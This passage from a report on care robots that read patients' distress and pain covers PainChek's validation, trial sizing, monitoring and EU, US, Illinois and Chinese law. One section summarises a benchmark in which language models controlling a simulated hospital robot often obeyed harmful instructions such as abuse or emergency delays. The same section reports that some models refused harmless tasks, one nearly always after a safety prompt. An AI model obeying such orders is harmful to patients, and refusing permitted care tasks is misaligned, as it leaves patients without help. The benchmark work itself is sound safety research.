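The researchers then had four members of their laboratory talk with a NAO robot that used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them discussed consciousness and the robot's nature and afterwards gave the conversation the highest score for strangeness, 5, while the robot's rating was 1. The model could detect discomfort that people put into words. When another participant ended by saying that they did not want to talk any more, the robot's rating of their enjoyment fell from 4 to 2.

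The comfort result is based on a single question and machine-translated transcripts, though it appeared again in artificial conversations written in English. Adding software-generated emotion labels and pictures of faces did not correct it, but real video might. Simply reversing the comfort score would be a mistake, because the pattern seems to come from people who were intrigued by a robot, whereas a patient may be uncomfortable because her hip hurts.

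### A pain tool that has reached the market

PainChek is an app for phones and tablets, not a robot, but it has gone further through the validation sequence than any social robot that reads faces. The user points the camera at the patient for three seconds, and software looks for nine facial signs of pain. The user then answers 33 yes-or-no items about the patient's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain.

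The face can therefore contribute at most nine of the 42 points. If the camera detected all nine facial signs and the nurse noticed nothing else, the score would indicate only mild pain. A study that validates the total score mainly tests a nurse's assessment with a checklist, so it can't be used to validate a robot that has only a camera.

Two studies compared the pain assessment tool PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale, another checklist that an observer fills in. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) used 302 paired assessments of 22 people with dementia. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) covered 103 nursing-home residents in the United States. In the American study, the two tools agreed on 92.7% of cases without pain but only 69.1% of cases of mild pain. Two of that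 study's five authors worked for PainChek.

The Abbey scale is itself an uncertain standard to validate against. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* found limited evidence for it overall, though different raters using it tend to agree. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, note that PainChek and the Abbey scale rest on similar ideas, so some agreement between them is expected.

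Sampson and colleagues tested PainChek, which had been used in nursing homes, on 63 people with dementia in six wards of two London hospitals. The third step requires this kind of test when a tool moves to new patients. At rest, PainChek found pain in 14% of assessments, whereas PAINAD found it in 40% of patients. After movement, the figures were 33% and 51%. The study cannot show which tool was right because it had no better ground truth, but a nurse using PAINAD would have considered treating far more people.

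Two raters using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category 78.3% of the time. That sounds high, but about 86% of all the assessments at rest were "no pain", so raters who guessed at these rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa shows how much better than chance the raters did, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.783 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.15

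Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every case falls into one category. Another measure, designed for this problem, gave 0.76. The researchers consider PainChek reliable in hospitals. The results suggest that the raters usually agreed when a patient seemed free of pain, but that there were too few other cases at rest to judge agreement on them well. Six of the items require knowledge of the patient's past week, which hospital staff may not have. When the researchers left these out, agreement rose to 86.7%.

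The FDA (2025) allowed PainChek onto the American market as an aid for trained staff assessing non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Its order requires developers of such tools to test them in the intended patients, under the expected conditions, against a relevant clinical standard. Developers must also show that users can interpret the result correctly, and the label must name groups in whom the tool may not work or has not been validated. According to the order, the tool is unsuitable for diagnosis or prognosis on its own. These requirements are sensible for the first three steps, and a robot that reads pain could reasonably be held to them, but they do not require a trial showing that patients fare better.

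### Whether patients are better off

*Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents. Such wide use shows that staff can fit the tool into their work, but not how many assessments were correct or whether treatment improved. A trial of PainChek's forerunner, listed in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, planned eight weeks of assessments without an independent control group. Any reduction in residents' pain might therefore have happened without the tool.

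A better trial would put the robot on every ward but show its readings to staff on only half of them. Patients in both groups would have the robot's company, so any difference between the groups would come from the readings. Researchers should randomise wards instead of patients, because a nurse who has learned to look for pain in one patient will probably look for it in the next. They should measure untreated pain, sedative use, falls and nursing time, since a robot could improve one and worsen another.

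Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 30% of patients have untreated pain in the evening and the readings could reduce this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

patients in each group. The 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 5%. Patients on the same ward resemble each other, which makes each additional one less informative. With 30 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, to about 710 per group, or 24 wards with the readings and 24 without. The 30%, 20% and 0.05 are invented, but most of the humanoid studies described earlier were far smaller than this.

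Combining small studies would help only if they measured the same things. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, reviewed 86 studies and found that the research was largely exploratory and that its designs and measures varied widely.

### Whether the robot would carry out a harmful order

A robot that reads patients correctly could still hurt them if the language model choosing its actions obeys harmful instructions. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robotic health attendant. Each model received a list of the robot's 11 skills and a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices. It then had to respond, one at a time, to 270 harmful instructions in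 nine categories, including physical abuse, privacy violations and delays in an emergency. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hospitals may have particular reason to choose open-weight models, because privacy rules can make it difficult to send patient data to an outside company. Newer models generally did better, and the newest ones tested date from April 2026, so a robot built today might have a lower violation rate.

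Further training on medical material did not reliably lower the violation rate. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically trained models with the general models they came from. The medical model had a lower violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.451). They suggest that training a model to answer clinical questions rewards compliance and may weaken its tendency to refuse. Most model families also refused instructions that resembled ordinary clinical orders, such as changing a device's settings, less often than instructions to steal or destroy things.

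A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the researchers rewrote each instruction in a harmless form. On average, the models refused 11.9% of these harmless versions. Such refusals can also harm a patient who needs the robot to do what it refuses.

The benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful orders, not whether it can read a patient whose signals are ambiguous. The woman lying still after her hip operation gives no order, and a model that refused all 270 orders could still record her as calm. The tests also took place entirely in simulation. The judge came from the same company as the models that wrote the instructions, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand.

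### After a software update

In this benchmark, Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 models with the highest violation rates and added a few sentences to their prompts reminding them to act responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of the harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. If a hospital using that model had added the reminder as a safety improvement without testing it, its robot would have refused almost every harmless instruction.

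After any change to the model, the prompt or the camera software, developers should run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and compare them case by case. If both versions read 400 of 500 recordings correctly, accuracy is 80% each time, but the new version may have corrected 30 old errors and made 30 new ones, with all the new errors in patients with Parkinson's disease. The robot would then be worse for people it was already likely to misread. The new version should next run for a period on current patients with its readings hidden from staff, because the old recordings may no longer match conditions on the ward and developers may have tuned the software to those recordings.

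A hospital cannot validate a system without knowing which version it is using. A company that hosts a language model can change it without changing how the robot looks. Lockwood and colleagues follow 2026 reporting guidelines for language models in human-robot interaction, listing each model's name and settings and the months they used it. Hospitals need at least this information from their suppliers. It makes a test repeatable, but does not show that the test included the right patients or a sound ground truth.

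### Frameworks and standards

*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that a robot's freedom to act should depend on both its competence and whether people could recover from its likely failures. Staff would have to be able to notice a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and the possible harm would have to be limited. If a robot that repositions patients failed any of these criteria, the hospital would restrict it, have it redesigned or refuse to use it.

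The framework is untested and concerns physical action, so it may not cover a robot that only talks and takes notes. The criteria are still useful for such a robot. If it wrongly records a patient as calm, staff can easily delete the entry, but the error fails the first criterion because they may never notice it.

A perspective article in *npj Health Systems* proposes a framework of six gates for healthcare robots that use foundation models, with safety checks throughout the robot's life. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the perspective's main concern is that software flaws and cyberattacks could cause physical harm. The perspective treats encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as mandatory, and recommends that testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sound. These tests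 address deliberate attacks, but a patient who says "fine" because she doesn't want to be a nuisance also misleads the robot. A hospital would need the patient studies described above to find out how often that happens.

Published standards can help a team decide what to test. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) applied BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, to a robotic arm meant to help nurses reposition and hold bedridden patients (*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system for nursing care*). They collected ethical risks from the literature, 16 nurses, and eight patients and relatives. They then wrote requirements to reduce each risk and chose a method for checking each requirement. The nurses worried most about safety and extra work, and one expected people to rely too much on the technology.

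This procedure lets a team turn a vague worry into something it can check, but it sets no limit on how many patients in pain a robot may mistake for calm before it is unfit for use. Critics have also pointed out that BS 8611 does not explain how to involve the people affected. Nielsen and colleagues interviewed only patients with sufficient cognitive skills, so those least able to correct a robot did not contribute directly to the list of risks.

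### What to count once the robot is in use

A robot that passed every test may still perform worse when the ward's patients, staff or lighting change. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring its performance during use, but most of the obvious things to count can be misleading.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Examine a random sample of patients whom the robot reads as fine | Staff learn of few misses without such a sample |
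| False alarms | Record what the nurse found at each call | Calls that nobody answers have no finding |
| Fallback rate | Count the exchanges in which the robot did not understand | A fall may mean more confident wrong guesses |
| Escalation rate | Count calls to staff and the time until someone responds | A fall may mean more misses |
| Near misses | Record wrong readings that staff corrected before any harm | A rise may mean better reporting |
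| Results by patient group | Break down all of the above by age, skin colour, language and diagnosis | Small groups produce unreliable figures |

Suppose that in one month the robot calls a nurse 300 times and 90 of the calls are right. It also produces 3,000 "calm" readings. Staff examine a random 150 of these patients soon after the reading and find that six, or 4%, needed help. If the same is true of all 3,000, the robot missed about 120 needs:

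estimated sensitivity = 90 / (90 + 120) ≈ 43%

If the hospital checked only the calls, it would know that 30% were right but not that the robot had missed more than half of the needs. The estimate is rough because, with six cases in 150, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5%, which puts the sensitivity between 67% and 26%. Several months of checks would narrow this range.

Results for smaller groups are even less certain. If 15 of the 150 patients had Parkinson's disease and none of them needed help, the rate of misses in this group could still be as high as 18%, by the same calculation as for harm in small trials (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The hospital should therefore check extra patients from the groups that the software is most likely to misread, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

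Before the robot arrives, the care provider should also decide which results would make it stop using the robot for a group of patients. A nurse in one of Nielsen and colleagues' focus groups expected that an employer who had paid a lot for a robot would want staff to use it. That pressure would make it harder to set a strict limit later.

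## What the law requires and who answers for harm

A care provider must follow the legal limits on a robot as well as its own. The legal limits depend less on how the software works than on whose emotions or intentions it reads and what the manufacturer sells it for. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules on reading emotions. Lawmakers postponed some of the Act's main duties in July 2026, so many older guides give the wrong dates.

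### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which software derives from features such as the face, voice or gait. *Recital 18*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, lists sadness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and also the detection of obvious expressions such as a smile, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

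The legal status of a program that analyses a lowered brow therefore depends on what it infers. The definition of emotion recognition covers a program that uses the brow to calculate anger or valence, but not one that uses it to estimate pain. Similarly, inferring from a patient's movements that she intends to leave is probably emotion recognition, but detecting that she has sat up is not.

A patient's words are not in themselves biometric data, so a language model that infers distress only from a transcript of "I feel dreadful" appears to fall outside the definition. The definition does cover a model that also analyses her tone of voice.

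### One robot, three readings

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a robot that uses its camera and microphone to score a patient's distress, her pain, and the stress of the nurse at her bedside.

| Reading | Emotion recognition? | Main legal consequence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's distress | Yes | Duty to inform her | Since 2 August 2026 |
| | | High-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 |
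| Patient's pain | No, a physical state | High-risk duties if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Nurse's stress | Probably | Ban, unless strictly for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |

The ban covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. *Recital 44* limits the exception to systems sold "strictly for medical or safety reasons", such as therapeutic use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude general monitoring of stress at work from this exception, though a hospital might argue that measuring nurses' stress protects patients because stressed nurses make mistakes. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could disagree.

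Hiding the nurse's score would not solve the hospital's problem, because the ban applies to inferring her emotions. If the software scores every face in view, the developers need to exclude staff before it does so. Relabelling the score "fatigue" would help only if the software measured fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions. Software that estimated whether a nurse intended to resign might therefore escape the ban while still counting as emotion recognition.

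The ban does not seem to cover patients, even though a ward is a workplace. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists software that detects anger in the voices of call-centre customers as high-risk, not prohibited, although a call centre is also a workplace. A patient on a ward is in a similar position to these customers. Reading her distress would then be lawful under the Act but high-risk, because *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition.

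The exclusion does not settle how pain detection should be classified. On the same page of examples, software that infers a disease from patients' gait and sorts them by stage counts as high-risk biometric categorisation, which means using biometric data to assign people to categories. A robot that sorts patients into "mild", "moderate" and "severe" pain from their faces does something similar, since pain is also health information. If regulators accept this comparison, the hospital would already have to tell patients about the pain score, and the score would be high-risk from December 2027 even if the software were not a medical device.

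### What the hospital has to tell patients

Article 50 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, clearly and accessibly, no later than their first exposure. This applies even if software analyses a recording later. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice need not state the system's purpose. A sign saying "This robot recognises emotions" might therefore satisfy Article 50 without telling a patient that the result could influence her doctor's forecast. EU data protection law separately requires the hospital to explain why it processes her data.

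A notice is of limited use to a patient with delirium. Article 50 does not require her agreement, so a hospital could comply without knowing whether she objects. The fine for failing to inform people can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### What high-risk status adds

A manufacturer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document and test it, and make it record events automatically. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

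- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A stop button would do little against a false "calm", because nothing would prompt a nurse to press it.

The hospital has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk covered by the Act, and report serious incidents. Before using the robot, the hospital must inform affected staff and their representatives. It must also tell patients if a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

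The duty concerning automation bias falls mainly on the manufacturer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this division of responsibility because design and working conditions both contribute to the bias. A manufacturer can warn nurses against relying too much on the robot, but it does not decide how many patients each nurse has.

A manufacturer can argue that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. A manufacturer that does so must document its assessment and register the system. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a robot that scores each patient's mood probably profiles them.

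### The new dates and the robots they leave out

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not postpone the ban on reading workers' emotions or the duty to inform patients.

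A system that reads patients' distress could be both a medical device and a use listed in Annex III. The amendment then requires its manufacturer to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but does not specify which of the two dates applies. Preparing for the earlier one would be safer. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will relax because product law already gives equivalent protection, so the manufacturer cannot yet know its exact obligations.

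Different rules apply to the robot's body. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Requirements under machinery law will cover AI that keeps a robot from hitting someone, and these must apply by August 2028. This change does not remove the rules for the software that reads a patient's face.

Robots sold before the deadlines may escape the high-risk duties for years. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to release a model early and avoid major improvements. A hospital buying a robot in 2028 should ask when the first unit of that model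 was sold, as well as when its own unit was made.

### When the software becomes a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and prognosis. Labels, instructions, advertising and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation count as evidence of that intention. A robot advertised as a monitor that alerts nurses to untreated pain is therefore probably a medical device, while an identical robot advertised as a companion that adapts its conversation to a patient's mood probably is not.

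Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside organisation must assess software in these classes. An AI medical device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act. A manufacturer can therefore avoid two sets of duties by making a more modest claim about the same software.

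In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) warned that care robots often fall between medical-device rules and standards for personal care, and that hospitals might repurpose the robots without proper safeguards. They also criticised the first draft of the AI Act for omitting healthcare applications from its list of high-risk uses. Because the distress reader recognises emotions, the final Act covers that function in both hospitals and shopping centres.

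A hospital that starts using the software of a companion robot that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose can count as the provider under the AI Act, with the duties that normally belong to the manufacturer. The original provider must then help by supplying documentation, information on known limitations and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a change. A doctor who only glances at the robot's mood score has probably not changed its purpose, but a hospital that builds the score into its discharge forecasts may have.

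In the United States, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. Claims in labels and advertising are again important evidence of that intent. The manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use the robot for something else does not by itself establish a new intended use.

US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a sensor for a medical purpose. A robot sold to detect pain from video would therefore be unlikely to qualify. The FDA regulated PainChek as a device even though trained staff complete most of its checklist. Software that only stores a patient's own pain score is much more likely to be exempt.

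### Illinois and China

Illinois restricts emotion detection more directly than the EU does. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, conduct therapeutic conversations, or independently make therapeutic decisions. Therapists can use AI to draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

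The law covers only therapy and psychotherapy, so it may not apply to a robot on a surgical ward that alerts a nurse to possible distress. If a psychologist uses the same reading during a session, the prohibition probably applies, however accurate the reading is. The prohibition protects clients from misreadings, but it also rules out a tool that might one day detect something a therapist has missed.

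China's internet regulator took almost the opposite approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft was issued for consultation, so providers would need to check any final version.

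Explicit words are a much clearer trigger for human takeover than a facial expression, but a desperate patient who says only "fine" might never prompt one. The draft also includes a more general duty to assess emotions, which would require software to make the uncertain readings that Illinois does not allow in therapy.

### Who had to do what

In a hypothetical case set in March 2028, a robot monitors an 82-year-old woman in an EU hospital. The robot's manufacturer first sold the model in January of that year, so the duties for uses listed in Annex III apply. At 10:30 pm the woman is frightened and confused, but lies still. The robot reports "calm", and the nurse skips the 2 am visit. At 4 am the woman tries to leave, falls and breaks her wrist.

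| Party | What it should have done | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test the robot on patients like her, state its limits and correct known faults | Test results by patient group, instructions, complaints, software changes |
| Model supplier | Give the manufacturer the agreed information and technical access | Contract, model version, known limitations, notices of changes |
| Hospital | Use the robot as instructed, provide enough competent staff and monitor results | Training, staffing, ward rules, checks of "calm" readings |
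| Nurse | Use reasonable professional judgement with the information and time she had | Nursing notes, what the screen displayed, time of each visit |

The manufacturer's responsibility depends on how it tested and advertised the robot and what warnings it gave. If it advertised the robot for older surgical patients but tested it only on healthy adults, the woman has a strong argument that the fault began with the manufacturer. If its instructions clearly excluded patients at risk of delirium and the hospital ignored them, more of the responsibility falls on the hospital. A warning buried in a long manual would be weaker evidence against the hospital, particularly if the company's advertisements showed such patients.

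Under the amended AI Act, a model supplier must agree in writing with the robot's manufacturer on the information, access and assistance the manufacturer needs to meet its duties, even if the supplier has never heard of the hospital. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. If the supplier replaced a hosted model in February and the robot's errors increased in March, the manufacturer could use the version history to connect the two. Without that history, the manufacturer might test the current model and find nothing wrong.

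The hospital's responsibility depends mostly on why the nurse skipped the visit. If a ward rule allowed nurses to replace a round with a "calm" reading, the decision was largely the hospital's. If the rule required a visit and the nurse had time to make it, her own conduct matters more. Under the AI Act, the deployer is the hospital, not an employee acting under its instructions. The nurse can still face a negligence claim or professional discipline under national law, although hospitals are often liable for their employees' negligence.

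A hospital needs more than a job title to prove that it supervised the robot. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. In this case the robot showed no abnormal behaviour that would trigger an intervention, so the hospital would also need records of the random checks that could have revealed false "calm" readings.

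### What the logs can prove

Useful logs would show when the robot took its reading, which software version it used, how certain the result was, and whether anyone saw it. With these logs and the nursing notes, investigators could tell whether a nurse ignored an alert or never received it. To check the reading itself, they would also need the video behind it, but the AI Act does not explicitly require an emotion reader to store that video.

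Hospitals must keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum may be too short for a lawsuit. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient generally has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If her daughter learns about the robot eight months after the fall, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

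If the hospital kept everything for years, it would hold intimate recordings of thousands of patients who were never harmed. It could instead preserve the relevant video and logs whenever a patient falls or deteriorates unexpectedly. This policy would not preserve evidence of harms that nobody recognised at the time, but it would have done so in this case.

### How the new liability directive helps the patient

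The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

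One missed case does not prove a defect, because a robot that detects 80% of distressed patients, as its manufacturer states, will still miss one in five. But suppose the hospital examined 20 distressed older patients and found that the robot had missed 12. If the robot really detected 80% of such patients and its errors were independent, it would miss 12 or more in only about one in 10,000 samples of that size. The woman would then have good evidence that the robot performed worse in patients like her than the manufacturer stated.

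She would have trouble getting such figures by herself. The directive helps in several ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
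3. If she establishes the defect and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she may only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the nurse would have skipped the 2 am visit whatever the robot reported.

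The postponement of the AI Act weakens one of these aids. Until a high-risk duty applies to a robot, the patient cannot use a breach of that duty to establish a presumption of defect. Nor can she do so with an older model that remains exempt because its design has not changed. She could still rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains fully liable to the patient when a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a nurse's, together cause the injury, although it may later seek a contribution from the other party. The supplier of a defective model can be liable too if the manufacturer integrated the model into the robot and the model made the robot defective.

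Claims against the hospital or the nurse usually depend instead on national negligence law, under which the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The patient may therefore find it easier to sue the robot's manufacturer than the hospital that decided how to use it.

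### Whether to name a responsible clinician

Many hospitals could respond to these rules by making a named clinician responsible for the robot's readings. Supporters reasonably argue that otherwise a patient may go unchecked, because the nurse assumes the robot checked her and the manufacturer assumes the nurse did. A named clinician knows the task is hers, and the patient's family knows whom to ask. She also has a reason to reject a robot that gives too little information. Professionals already answer for how they use thermometers, test results and colleagues' notes, so it would be odd to excuse them from judging a robot's report.

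Naming someone as responsible can also improve the hospital's decisions before any harm occurs. If a senior nurse must approve the robot for her ward, she can ask how often it misses distress in older patients and refuse it if the supplier has no answer. This works only if her refusal stands even when the hospital has already paid for the robot.

Critics object that naming a clinician on a form does not give them the means to find an error. The night nurse saw "calm", received no alert and may have had 29 other patients. Holding her responsible would punish her without making the next misreading easier to catch. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning against treating human oversight as "a panacea".

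Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, found that people assigned more moral responsibility to a human carer than to a robot. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight short stories about a patient who refuses medication. In each story, a human or robot carer either accepted the refusal or put the patient's health first. Because each story had only one carer, the study did not test how people divide blame between a robot and the nurse supervising it. It also did not test how judges apply liability law.

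The two sides disagree less if responsibility depends on what the clinician could have done. A clinician needs evidence that does not come from the robot, time to examine it, and authority to act on it. A doctor who cuts a patient's rehabilitation because a robot labelled her "unmotivated" usually has all three, since he can visit her before deciding. It is fair to hold him responsible. The night nurse may have had none of them, particularly if the ward had replaced her round with the robot's reading. In that case the hospital should name the manager who approved the replacement as responsible, because that person could have kept the 2 am visit.
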